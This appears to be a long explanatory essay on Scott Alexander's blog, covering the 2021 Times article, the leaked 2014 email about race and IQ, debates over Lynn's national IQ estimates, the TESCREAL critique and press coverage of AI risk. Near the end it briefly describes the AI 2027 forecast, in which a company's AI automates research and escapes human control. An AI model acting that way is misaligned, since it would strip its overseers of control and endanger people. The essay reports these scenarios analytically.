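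On the day the article appeared, Aaronson wrote that it could have been worse and that he would gladly talk to Metz again. Two days later, in a follow-up post, he called it a "hit piece", and his commenters had persuaded him to stop cooperating with Metz. By 2024, rationalists were warning one another not to speak to Metz at all, so his later reporting on AI would depend more on people outside the community.

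### What readers learned about AI risk

AI was a minor subject in the article, and Metz mostly raised it when describing people. He listed "the rise of artificial intelligence" among the blog's topics and introduced Eliezer Yudkowsky as a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". He wrote that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, shared the rationalists' belief that AI could turn against humanity, and that because of this they felt they were among the few who were ready to build it safely.

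Aaronson objected to both descriptions. Stuart Russell, a widely recognised AI expert, credits Yudkowsky with a central role in starting the field of AI safety, and a reader who knew that would have thought differently of the self-described researcher. On DeepMind, Aaronson thought Metz had made a wish to be careful seem "vaguely sinister". He suggested that Metz could have used the same facts to introduce the founders as advocates for safety amid a reckless rush to invest.

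The phrase about Yudkowsky is accurate but incomplete. He had no conventional credentials, and even Smith, who was attacking the article, called him "sort of" an AI researcher, so the condescension did not depend on anyone's view of the blog's politics. The sentence about DeepMind seems fairer than Aaronson allowed. It correctly describes some of the people most afraid of the technology as the ones building it, which is odd. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* made a similar complaint from the perspective of people worried about AI.

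Metz's critics could not find the argument about AI risk in his article. The article mentioned that some people believed AI might turn on humanity, in a story that also covered white supremacists in a comment section, Charles Murray and a hostile investor, but it gave no reasons for or against the belief. Yglesias thought this neglect of ideas was the article's greatest failure. He wanted readers to know that rationalists consider the risk of human extinction so important that the difference between a 0.1% and a 0.001% probability can matter enormously, though he said he did not find such calculations very enlightening himself.

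## The dispute over Alexander's own views on race, 2021 to 2026

Metz had written mostly about the people Alexander associated with. He only hinted at Alexander's own beliefs, in a passage about Charles Murray, and Alexander said the hint was false. Topher Brennan, an online acquaintance who had argued with Alexander about neoreaction years before, thought it was accurate. In February 2021, soon after the Times article appeared, Brennan published an email from Alexander to prove it. From then on, critics could quote Alexander's private words on race, and they focused less on his commenters.

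### The 2014 email

Alexander sent the email on 20 February 2014, four months after *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, to continue an argument that had begun on Facebook. Brennan had been criticising rationalists for tolerating neoreactionaries. Alexander had promised him a list of important things the neoreactionaries were right about. In the email, he offered "the strongest argument I can" for reading the neoreactionaries.

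Alexander put race at the top of the list: "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct." He supported this with two links. One was to a long blog post arguing that the gap in average test scores between black and white Americans is probably highly heritable. The other was to a piece by the right-wing blogger Steve Sailer about a survey of intelligence researchers on the sources of that gap. Alexander then asked Brennan never to tell anyone, even in confidence. Alexander wrote that he would probably leave the internet forever or "seek some sort of horrible revenge" if Brennan did.

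The other items concern politics and history. Alexander thought the public response to HBD was abysmal. He praised a LessWrong comment whose author had come to distrust academic findings that suit academics' politics, though Alexander had voted it down because he didn't want it on the site. He suspected that discomfort about race had discredited IQ tests, leading employers to demand degrees instead and so causing debt and social immobility. He also thought the reactionaries were right about corporal punishment. He wrote that RationalWiki was almost never outrageously wrong but taught him nothing, while the neoreactionaries produced "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold", and that he could ignore the garbage.

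Alexander also dismissed much of the reactionary movement. He wrote that becoming a reactionary would be "stupid", and he wanted reactionaries to stop talking about monarchy, feudalism, traditional gender roles and the "Cathedral", Yarvin's name for the universities and newspapers that he thinks run society. Alexander said he criticised them partly because his posts on reaction or gender drew about five times the usual traffic, and partly because he liked some reactionaries and hoped to improve their thinking. He also wanted to spread "the good parts of Reactionary thought", which he said he could do better as a critic than as a member. He thought his FAQ might have inspired some of the recent press interest in the movement.

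Newcomer saw this as an explicit strategy of quietly embracing reactionaries while keeping a public distance from them. *The Scott Alexander Email*, by segyges, is the most detailed hostile reading and goes further, concluding that Alexander attacked neoreactionary ideas in order to promote them. The email partly supports this, because Alexander did see his criticism as a way to pass on the parts he liked. But in the FAQ he mostly attacked monarchism and the claim that society is in decline. In a message he expected to stay secret, he told Brennan that reactionaries should discard monarchism, among other things, so his opposition to it was evidently sincere.

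On race, segyges's method of following the links works well. Given what Alexander linked to, it is hard to avoid concluding that he thought genes likely explain some of the black-white gap in test scores. But segyges later goes beyond what Alexander wrote, by restating this as a belief in "the supremacy of the White race over the Black" and by suggesting that a remark about bad modern poetry was really about black students entering universities.

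segyges also noticed that Alexander told Brennan crime had risen tenfold in a century, although the FAQ had explained why such figures mislead. To segyges this suggested that Alexander was lying or that something was wrong with him. There is a duller explanation. Alexander's note retreating from the FAQ's section on decline dates from March 2014, within weeks of the email, so he was probably changing his mind.

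The email is limited as evidence of Alexander's views because he was arguing for one side, and he therefore listed the movement's merits and passed quickly over its faults. But Brennan was a sceptic, and an admission about HBD was more likely to alarm him than to win him over, which is a reason to think Alexander meant it. The view was not entirely hidden, since Alexander's March 2013 summary of neoreaction had already praised a defence of the biological explanation. The email added his estimate of how likely that explanation was, and evidence that he was holding something back.

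The email is very probably genuine. Brennan deleted the screenshots but told Newcomer that they were "100% real". When Newcomer asked Alexander whether he contested them, Alexander replied that he didn't want more pieces written about him. He answered "No" when asked whether he had said anything about the email. The philosopher David Thorstad later wrote to him with the same question, and he again declined to answer. Thorstad also publicly asked for credible denials from anyone and found none.

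One critic, the essayist Kiera Havens, writes in a passage that Korman quotes that Alexander did post a "categorical denial" on another of his websites, but she doesn't quote it. Thorstad noted that Alexander has disowned some other remarks attributed to him, so Havens may have been thinking of a statement about those. Alexander's silence about the email is not a confession, since he had said he wanted less coverage. But he has a large audience and has had more than five years to call the email a forgery.

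### Publishing a private message

Brennan defended publication by saying that he and Alexander were only vague acquaintances, and that Alexander had not first asked to tell him something in confidence. segyges adds that someone cannot create an obligation by disclosing a secret and then demanding silence. segyges also argues that a document's origin is no reason to ignore it, since the public learned about the planning of the Vietnam War from papers the government wanted to hide. But segyges concedes that leaking some secrets, such as an affair, mostly shows that somebody wanted to embarrass the victim.

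As far as anyone knows, Brennan broke no promise. But most people think a private letter deserves some protection even without one, partly because people need somewhere to try out opinions they may later drop. However, Alexander had just publicly accused the Times of misrepresenting his views on race. His sentence about HBD bears directly on that accusation, and readers who were condemning Metz on Alexander's word had an interest in seeing it. This argument is much weaker for the rest of the message, including his opinion of modern poetry and the names of the commenters he liked.

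Korman hesitated to reprint an email that he thought Alexander had sent in confidence, but did so because it was already circulating and he found it too illuminating to ignore. RationalWiki's article *Scott Alexander* was citing it by March 2021. The email also changed some opinions inside the community. One former rationalist gave it as a reason for leaving, along with Yudkowsky's defence of Alexander and other members' refusal to see a problem. This person said Alexander believed that black people are genetically too stupid to govern themselves, which goes far beyond anything in the email.

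### "The Beigeness"

Sandifer's 2021 essay *The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing* offers an explanation for why so many liberal readers failed to notice Alexander's views, if he held them. In the passage Korman quotes, she argues that his prose works by "logorrheic beigeness". He makes readers feel they are thinking seriously and at length, while he says very little from one moment to the next. She says his weak arguments add up to banality at best and something "deeply destructive" at worst, and that his posts are so long that nobody can easily find conclusive evidence against him, "which is of course the point". YourNetworkIsHaunted, an anonymous admirer of the essay, summarises her as saying that Alexander implies his conclusions through metaphor and omission, and so never has to argue for them.

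Her description fits the passage on biology in the 2013 summary of neoreaction, where Alexander praises and links to a defence of the biological explanation, then drops the subject. A reader is left thinking the argument is strong, though Alexander has given no argument that anyone could refute. The passage is also buried between two disclaimers in a very long post. But he states his opinion of the linked defence outright and asks for rebuttals, which would be odd if he were trying to avoid scrutiny.

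Sandifer's description fits other posts badly. Korman quotes the journalist Kevin Drum, who noticed that Alexander had written in one place that US Food and Drug Administration staff usually carry out their mandate well, and in another that the agency does something stupid and destructive "every single hour of every single day". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and Drum was right to complain. The second is not beige, though, and *Untitled* was not mild either. Her theory is more convincing about Alexander's posts on race than about the whole blog.

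Alexander's style alone is not enough evidence for her claim about intent. In a comment that Korman also reproduces, he said that a post took him a couple of hours and that he didn't see why writing should be much slower than talking. People who write as fast as they talk tend to write too much, whether or not they are hiding anything. But the 2014 email shows that he thought about what to say publicly about race, so his caution on that subject was probably deliberate, even if the length of his posts was not.

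The American Conservative's *On Writing Around Censors* defended this kind of caution. It blamed a censorious society for penalizing clear writing, and argued that careful oblique writing can clarify thought and perhaps even uncover truth. It accepts much of Sandifer's description but disputes who is at fault. When a writer is oblique, however, readers can't check the unstated argument or tell a moderate opinion from a strong one expressed moderately.

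### Thorstad's case

The longest case against Alexander on race came from a philosopher, Thorstad, whose blog, Reflective Altruism, mostly criticises the arguments of effective altruists. In 2024 he was publishing a series on HBD among people connected with effective altruism and rationalism. His instalment on Astral Codex Ten appeared on 31 October, and Gaensbauer (2024) brought it to the attention of effective altruists a few days later in *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)*.

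Thorstad reproduced the whole email and drew six conclusions from it, giving evidence for each. He also cited public remarks and associations from more than a decade of Alexander's writing. He credited Alexander with a successful criticism of neoreaction and with some posts in support of social justice, and said that these were compatible with his conclusions.

His rule was to publish nothing whose authenticity he had significant reason to doubt, and he left out several documents because he couldn't adequately confirm them. He told readers that he couldn't verify the email, labelled it "alleged" and promised to correct and apologise for any false attribution. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether Alexander wrote a sentence, but it doesn't help determine what he meant by it, which was the subject of the best replies.

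Thorstad reported that Alexander would appoint Charles Murray "welfare czar" if he were president. The remark comes from a Tumblr post answering a reader who asked what Alexander would do if he woke up as Donald Trump on inauguration day. His other choices included Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, for the Treasury, and Bernie Sanders for Labor. He later said the post's foreign policy was "kind of joking". Some readers thought the jokes still reflected his real sympathies, and they may be right, since he had already written that he agreed with Murray about poverty. But that agreement concerns welfare, so the list adds almost nothing to the evidence about his views on race.

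Thorstad also raised Alexander's sympathy for Project Prevention, an American charity that pays drug addicts to be sterilised or to use long-term contraception. In 2012 Alexander had asked readers of his old LiveJournal how they would design a eugenics programme for a fictional society. One mentioned the charity, and Alexander replied, in a comment Korman quotes, that he would probably donate to it, though he would feel better about "something more reversible". Thorstad described the charity's plans to work in Haiti as a slide into open eugenics. A critic of his post replied that, by the charity's own figures, about 61% of its clients by 2022 were white and 21% black. The figures are evidence against the idea that the charity exists to reduce the number of black people, but many people would find paying addicts for an irreversible operation disturbing whatever the clients' race.

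Much of the remaining evidence, including some that Korman relies on, concerns Alexander's associations. In 2020 Alexander asked his readers to help Stephen Hsu, then vice-president of research at Michigan State University, whom Korman accuses of associating with racist pseudoscientists. Alexander called Hsu a friend of the blog and credited him with helping thousands of people understand genetics. People can defend a friend's job without sharing his opinions, so no single case like this shows much, but the pattern is harder to dismiss. A reader who otherwise admired Alexander asked why he had linked to so many HBD writers if he didn't want their ideas to spread a little, and the 2014 email suggests that he did want this at the time.

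Several of Thorstad's critics complained that he never showed that anything Alexander had said was false. He didn't need to show this to establish what Alexander believes, but he also expected readers to think worse of Alexander for believing it, and that judgment depends on whether the belief is false, harmful, or reached carelessly. Others thought he had read the email without charity, counting neoreactionary ideas against Alexander when Alexander had called most of them garbage. This is a good objection to using the email as evidence of Alexander's views on monarchy or women, but not on HBD, which he listed among the ideas he considered valuable.

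The occasions when Alexander argued against hereditarians are harder to interpret. He may have thought they were wrong, or he may have worried that being associated with them would hurt his influence. He gives both kinds of reason in the email, so his public disagreement with them doesn't establish what he privately thinks.

One defender of Alexander told Thorstad that the post undermined Thorstad's credibility on other topics. Another reader replied that Thorstad's arguments about effective altruism could be judged separately. This reader said he distrusted Alexander's political judgment but still valued his writing on antidepressants.

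### Lynn's national IQ estimates

In January 2025 Alexander wrote about race and intelligence under his own name in the Astral Codex Ten post *How To Stop Worrying And Learn To Love Lynn's National IQ Estimates*. Richard Lynn, a British psychologist, tried to estimate the average IQ of every country. In a typical paper his figures ranged from 60 for Malawi to 108 for Singapore. An IQ of 60 would count as an intellectual disability in a rich country, so many people find the estimates both racist and absurd, but Alexander argued that they need not be either.

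Alexander answered the charge of racism by comparing Lynn's figure for Malawi with IQ scores in the United States, where white people average about 100 and black people about 85. If genes explained the entire American gap, he argued, Africans should also average about 85, because their genes are broadly similar to those of black Americans. Lynn's figure for Malawi is 25 points lower, so something in the environment must account for the difference. Obvious candidates include parasitic worms, which about 30% of Malawians carry, and limited schooling, since only 40% of students finish eighth grade. Alexander wrote that anyone who thinks environment causes racial gaps should therefore welcome Lynn's figure and see it as a reason to fund nutrition, health care and schools.

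The arithmetic is sound given the assumptions, but it doesn't address the question critics attack him on, which is how much of the 15-point American gap is genetic. Genes could explain at most 15 of the 40 points between white Americans and Malawians. Malawi's average could still be 60 whether genes explain all of the American gap or none of it. Alexander acknowledged that the finding does not disprove a genetic component. He mentioned Murray's estimate of 50% and gave no figure of his own.

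He also claimed that anyone who insists on a Malawian average in the 80s must abandon the environmental explanation. That would be a serious problem for someone who trusted the tests and got 85 from them, but not for someone who thinks the tests cannot support any number.

Alexander answered the charge of absurdity with an explanation borrowed from Emil Kirkegaard, a hereditarian blogger. He argued that most of the intellectually disabled people one meets have a condition such as Down's syndrome, which also affects speech and movement. A person with an IQ of 60 and no such condition, he wrote, would seem fairly normal and could do manual labour, basic retail "or writing for the New York Times".

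Scientific objections to Lynn's data start with the samples. The Dutch psychologist Jelte Wicherts reviewed the African studies and put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa at about 82, against Lynn's 70. Alexander knew this, because years earlier he had copied out a passage about it in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Hive Mind"*. According to that passage, Wicherts's figure was higher partly because he excluded students from poor and badly nourished families, so which average is right depends partly on whom it is meant to describe. Lynn's data also contain clear errors. *Jelte Wicherts lays down the stats on IQ* (2010), on Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes researchers who had to drop Equatorial Guinea from an analysis because Lynn and his co-author Tatu Vanhanen had based its figure on intellectually disabled children in Spain.

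In *National IQs (Probably) Aren't Valid*, the demographer Lyman Stone (2025) examined the current version of the database and found that its compilers average whatever samples they have, weighted only by size. One American sample consists of 176 Native American students who had been referred for testing. The Cambodian samples, all from the capital, give IQs of about 60 for university students born around 1973, about 80 for students born around 1992, and about 100 for children born around 2007. Either Cambodians gained about 40 points in little more than a generation or the measurements are nearly worthless. One would expect a real gain to help the economy, but income per person grew by 29% from 1995 to 2000 and by only 20% from 2015 to 2020.

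Stone was responding to Cremieux's *National IQs Are Valid*, which argues that Lynn's original figures replicate. Stone conceded that Cremieux knew far more about IQ testing than he did, and that a country's average score helps predict its growth. But he objected that changes in the scores don't help predict growth.

Alexander replied to his critics in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*, where he tried to explain why Malawians seem so much more capable than an IQ of 60 suggests. His rough guess attributed 5% of the gap to bad data, 5% to crude cultural bias in the tests, 40% to the possibility that IQ stops meaning the same thing among people with very little schooling, and 50% to mistaken ideas about what a low IQ looks like. The 40% is a large concession, and he admitted that he should have stressed the point in the original post. A commenter who had lived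 for 18 months among mostly illiterate people described an older neighbour who needed help to see the arm and the body in a black-and-white photograph. Such a person would do badly on a puzzle test for reasons that have little to do with how well she runs her life.

Alexander gave little weight to the flaws in Lynn's data because he thought later research had confirmed the pattern. He cited World Bank figures on school learning and a newer set of IQ estimates that puts Malawi at 66, though he noted that the people behind those estimates had ties to Lynn and to scientific racism. The World Bank figures confirm that African pupils get low marks, but they can't show that a given score reflects the same ability in Malawi as in Singapore, as Lynn's ranking assumes.

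Alexander said one of Stone's objections gave him the most pause. If Malawi's average is 60 and scores spread out as they do elsewhere, about one person in six would fall below 45 and one in 44 below 30. In rich countries, people with scores that low usually depend on others for care, yet most Malawians are subsistence farmers, who have to plan for a whole season. Alexander could only suggest that below some level, IQ must stop being a guide to practical skill. That may well be true, but it would make the estimates much less interesting.

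A reader also objected that Alexander had been far too gentle about Lynn. The reader said that Lynn edited *Mankind Quarterly*, a white supremacist journal, sat on the board of the Pioneer Fund, which had once distributed a Nazi film about eugenics, and described himself as a racist. "No contesting any of this," Alexander answered. He thought the debate over Lynn's methods was now only of historical interest. A racist can collect accurate data, but Lynn also had to decide which odd samples should represent which countries, and a reader has less reason to trust those decisions when the person making them wanted a particular result.

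### What the record supports

Critics and defenders often conflate four positions on the claim that genes explain part of the difference in average intelligence between races: that people should be allowed to discuss it, that it is plausible, that it is true, and that it should guide policy. Defenders tend to treat evidence that someone finds the claim plausible as showing only that they think people should be allowed to discuss it, while critics often treat the same evidence as proof that they believe the claim or want it to guide policy.

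Nobody disputes that Alexander thinks the claim may be discussed, and he has said publicly that he finds it plausible. In 2024, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he reviewed a book against civil rights law by the right-wing writer Richard Hanania. He interpreted Hanania as believing that "race realism", another name for HBD, is most likely true but too frightening to talk about. He added that he was generally against exposing people for such beliefs, because they should be free to hide opinions that others would punish. He also wrote that he sympathised with some of these positions and placed "medium probability on some weak forms of them".

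That sentence makes the argument over the leaked email less important. Defenders can no longer say that the case depends on a private message, or that Alexander rejects HBD.

It is less clear whether he thinks the claim is true. In 2014 he wrote "probably", which usually means more than a 50% chance, but in the same sentence he retreated to the weaker claim that nobody could disprove it. "Medium probability" in 2024 could be 40% or 60%. "Weak forms" is vaguer still. It might mean that genes account for a point or two of the American gap or for a good deal of it, and the difference matters scientifically and politically. He does not treat the matter as settled in either statement.

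Some critics also cite his 2017 remark that "hereditarian left" was about as close as he was likely to get to a useful label for himself. According to the article he was recommending, which Korman excerpts, genes help predict differences between individuals within populations of similar ancestry, and this has no bearing on anyone's worth. Accepting those claims does not commit him to any view about differences between races.

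The evidence on Alexander's policy views is mixed. Since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, American employers have risked lawsuits for using a test that one race passes more often than another, unless they can show that the job requires it. If average abilities differed between races for genetic reasons, unequal results would be weaker evidence of discrimination, and the case for the rule would be weaker too. Alexander had complained about the decline of IQ testing in the 2014 email, and in the review ten years later he set out Hanania's objections to the rule with evident sympathy. But he also corrected Hanania's account of a harassment case at Tesla and pointed out that the book ignores the obvious reply that the law exists to fight inequality. Many people oppose the rule for reasons unrelated to genetics. Alexander came close to linking the genetic claim to the case against the rule, but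 did not clearly endorse that link.

The measures Alexander has most clearly recommended, such as a basic income and iodised salt to protect children's brains in poor countries, would help people who do badly on tests. His interest in eugenics, including the charity for addicts, concerned voluntary payments, not race. None of the critics discussed here quotes him as proposing that anyone treat individuals differently because of their race.

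## How writing about AI risk has used the blog, 2021 to 2026

Scott Alexander and his blog have a small part in the argument that people who worry about AI inherited racist ideas about intelligence. Academics and reporters wrote a great deal about these people in the few years after spring 2021, and the harshest critics made this accusation, mostly by quoting people other than Alexander. They already had plenty of material about him to quote, including the New York Times article and the leaked email about HBD.

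### The argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres wrote the best-known version, "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the risks of large language models. Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist, someone who thinks our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They wanted to know why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost anything a human mind can. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, has a web page for the paper called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. There, she and Torres trace the values behind much of this effort to Anglo-American eugenics.

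TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The Extropians were a libertarian branch of that movement, with their own institute from 1988 to 2006. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to overtake humanity, and cosmists want posthuman minds to spread through space and re-engineer it.

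Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Globaia has published a guide to it for general readers. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Transhumanism came out of eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The first eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the 1990s genetic engineering made a second wave possible, in which people would choose improvements for themselves and see them within a generation.
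2. The other movements grew up around transhumanism and share its members. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later became very influential among effective altruists, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong.
3. The old attitudes survived. On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom counted "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, among the risks to humanity's future. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system for people that deducted points for an IQ of 100. Leading figures have also cited Charles Murray with approval.
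4. People in these movements pay for AGI. Gebru and Torres name Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and several other current and former billionaires, who have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.
5. Nobody can build AGI safely. Engineers test a machine against its purpose, and a machine meant for everything has no definite purpose to test. Companies should build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

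Alexander's one clear appearance is in Globaia's guide, which follows the paper's table of who belongs to which movement. The guide lists him under Rationalism as an "influential Rationalist writer", alongside Yudkowsky and three wealthy donors. Neither the guide nor Jaiswal's summary cites anything he wrote. He may be one of the leading figures who cite Murray with approval, which would be the blog's largest contribution to the argument. But the third step doesn't depend on him, because it also rests on Bostrom's paper, the mailing list and the scoring system.

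The steps vary a lot in strength. Huxley's presidency is well documented, and the messages from 1996 are good evidence about the people who wrote them. Gebru and Torres go further and call such attitudes "pervasive" in the community, but quotations from prominent members can't establish how common they are. The point about testing doesn't depend on the history, and a transhumanist could accept it.

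Gebru and Torres don't think AGI would be safe, but they object to warnings of extinction. In their view, such warnings let companies pose as humanity's protectors while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the harm. This argument is about who benefits from the warnings and leaves open whether they are correct.

The history would matter more if the case for AI risk depended on an idea that only a eugenicist would accept. The case can be made without the likeliest candidate, the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. If IQ testers made that quantity up, "superintelligence" may not mean much either, but machines would still be dangerous if they beat people at planning, persuasion and engineering. Alexander's 2015 post on OpenAI, for example, didn't depend on any theory of IQ.

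Torres has since said something very similar about the danger. In October 2025 Torres attacked Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares hide what they hope for. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman successors, and thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mind only the second. Yudkowsky had said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed themselves, though he added, as Torres reports, that this was not the choice we face. Torres calls the outlook "digital eugenics".

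Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, perhaps as carelessly as people destroy an ant colony when they pave a road. Torres thinks such a machine is nowhere near, but doubts that anyone could ever control one. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop until safety research catches up, while Torres wants a permanent ban. Torres, who helped coin the term TESCREAL, is therefore more pessimistic about controlling superintelligence than Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known pessimist. The article doesn't mention Alexander.

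### The replies

Most of the replies are about whether the seven movements belong together. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog answered Torres in *Against TESCREALISM* in 2023, before the paper came out. He called the argument from origins a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from. By that reasoning, he wrote, a man whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist too. He also thought overlapping membership was a poor reason to treat several movements as one, because a critic could then blame all of them for a word a eugenicist had coined for one.

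This defense works against the Huxley example, but not against the mailing list or the scoring system, which Gebru and Torres offer as evidence of what people in these movements have believed within living memory. To answer that evidence, a defender would have to show that the examples are unrepresentative or don't mean what Gebru and Torres think.

The longest reply was Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. (This is not the Brennan who published Alexander's email.) Brennan thought the label had some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths, but both expect AI to decide the future and both want minds descended from ours to spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would similarly notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objected that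 Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

Brennan mainly disputes Torres's argument that longtermists would harm living people for the sake of trillions of imaginary ones. Brennan argues that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger within decades, and that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. If so, the underlying disagreement is about facts, because someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction in thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

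The arithmetic supports this. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, not counting anyone yet to be born. The case for worrying depends on longtermism only when the probability is tiny. But Brennan was mostly answering Torres's other essays and did not discuss the history of eugenics. The reply makes a strong case that a person can worry about AI without accepting the whole bundle, but it doesn't address whether some people who worry about AI hold ugly views about race.

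*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the same method to Torres and Gebru. It criticized the debate for focusing mostly on whether the grouping was fair, and traced their language about millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. This has the same weakness as the argument from Huxley, since a criticism with theological origins can still be right.

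Effective altruists mention Alexander more readily when they discuss the subject among themselves. One of them, explaining why some people in the humanities find talk of genetic enhancement horrifying, added that a few prominent members of the movement go further and hold "extremely controversial views about race". This person named Alexander and Bostrom as examples, qualifying that Bostrom had held such views "at least at one point". The person was inclined to defend the movement, but cited Alexander more directly than Jaiswal or Globaia does.

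### AI safety as a culture

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) took a much more detached approach in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They asked how the AI safety community sustains itself, and called it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, had merged into one community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other.

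Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know whether her subject is doing any good. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company, where she reads the community's papers in her spare time. She eventually realises that this community is influencing how journalists and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues also write that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for many of the community's organisations and projects in 2022, and that the community carried on after the fund collapsed with his cryptocurrency exchange.

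The student in the story comes to AI safety without Slate Star Codex, though the blog would fit easily into her story because it had introduced some effective altruists to their movement.

Shared background affects how much the community's agreement about AI risk should count. Suppose ten experts tell a minister that AI could be catastrophic. If all ten joined the same student group, read the same book and now compete for the same prizes, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate judgments, and perhaps not much stronger than one. They could still be right, since true beliefs spread through communities as well as false ones, so the minister would have to look at their reasons. Agreement among critics who learned about the community from each other should also count for less.

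Rationalists reacted very differently to this paper than to TESCREAL. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post got three comments. One reader found the paper hard to read and couldn't find its main point, the poster explained that someone else had written it, and the third comment was about formatting.

### Reporters and the rationalist scene

Journalists referred to Alexander more than academics did, usually as a local celebrity. For *Among the AI Doomsayers*, a New Yorker article, Marantz (2024) spent time with people in the Bay Area who fear AI and with the "effective accelerationists" who want to build it faster. At one gathering, a guest asked the AI researcher Katja Grace whether she had read the previous day's post by "Scott", which discussed recent advances in AI safety. Grace, who was dating Alexander, hadn't read it. Marantz explained that Alexander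 was one of the scene's "microcelebrities" and that people often used only his first name.

In this scene, people at a party expect one another to know Alexander's opinions on AI safety. Marantz took the case against the doomers from Gebru, who told him that the same people alternate between selling utopia and selling doom, with money from the billionaires who build the systems. She objects to the funding and the sales pitch, and her objection doesn't depend on anything Alexander wrote about race.

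ZMD told Cade Metz, who hadn't read Marantz's article, that he and the people he talked to thought it was much fairer than Metz's. The magazine Arc used Alexander in a similar way in an article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, introducing him as an "influential blogger" and borrowing his old joke from LessWrong about the future of the species being in the hands of a man who writes fan fiction.

The Guardian focused much more on race. In June 2024 it reported on Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley run as a conference centre by Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that also runs LessWrong. The administrators of the bankrupt FTX wanted to recover almost $5 million that they alleged had helped to buy the property. The Guardian reported that events there, including a forecasting conference called Manifest, had given a platform to people with links to eugenics and scientific racism. Richard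 Hanania, whose book Alexander had reviewed that year, was among the speakers. The organisers replied that they had invited people for their interest in forecasting, not their views on race.

That answer is reasonable for any one speaker but less satisfying for a whole programme, since a conference that welcomes people whom others refuse will attract more than its share of them, as the Culture War thread did. The Guardian's evidence about who spoke at the venue bears on what the organisers will tolerate, but not on whether AI might escape control.

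Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, criticized the ideas themselves in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that the futures technology billionaires promise, including superintelligent machines and cities on Mars, are bad science as well as bad ethics. He doubted that exponential trends in computing could continue and that intelligence is a single quantity a machine could keep increasing. Objections like these could show that concern about AI risk is mistaken. Readers can judge them without having an opinion of the rationalists, and can compare them with what AI systems have done since 2025.

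Metz also kept writing about the community. In a June 2023 explainer for the Times on how AI might destroy humanity, he traced the worry to Yudkowsky, whose online posts, he wrote, had "spawned a community of believers". In August 2025 he reported from Lighthaven under a headline about Silicon Valley's "techno-religion". He now explained the rationalists to outsiders mainly through religion rather than race. The comparison is arguably more damaging to AI risk concern than anything in his 2021 article, because it concerns the belief itself. Calling people believers implies that they have no good reasons for their view, whereas someone with objectionable commenters may still have excellent ones. But the comparison needs support like any other argument, and a predicted catastrophe's resemblance to Judgement Day doesn't show how likely the catastrophe is.

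Some people distrusted Metz in turn. ZMD had met him at a protest organised by Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI systems, and readers of their published conversation argued about whether anyone should speak to him. One commenter said that doing so would help Metz to misrepresent "the entire AI safety scene". His article about the blog had led this commenter to expect bad faith in anything he wrote about AI. Another, who had talked to Metz in 2020, thought he was closed-minded and frustrating but not dangerous.

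### *AI 2027*

The forecast *AI 2027* is the clearest test of whether journalists would bring up the old quarrels, because Alexander's name is on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and published it with four co-authors in April 2025. *AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its own research and within a few years loses control of its AI. The team explained on the project's website that Alexander had volunteered to rewrite their material in an engaging style, so he was responsible for much of the prose but relatively little of the forecast.

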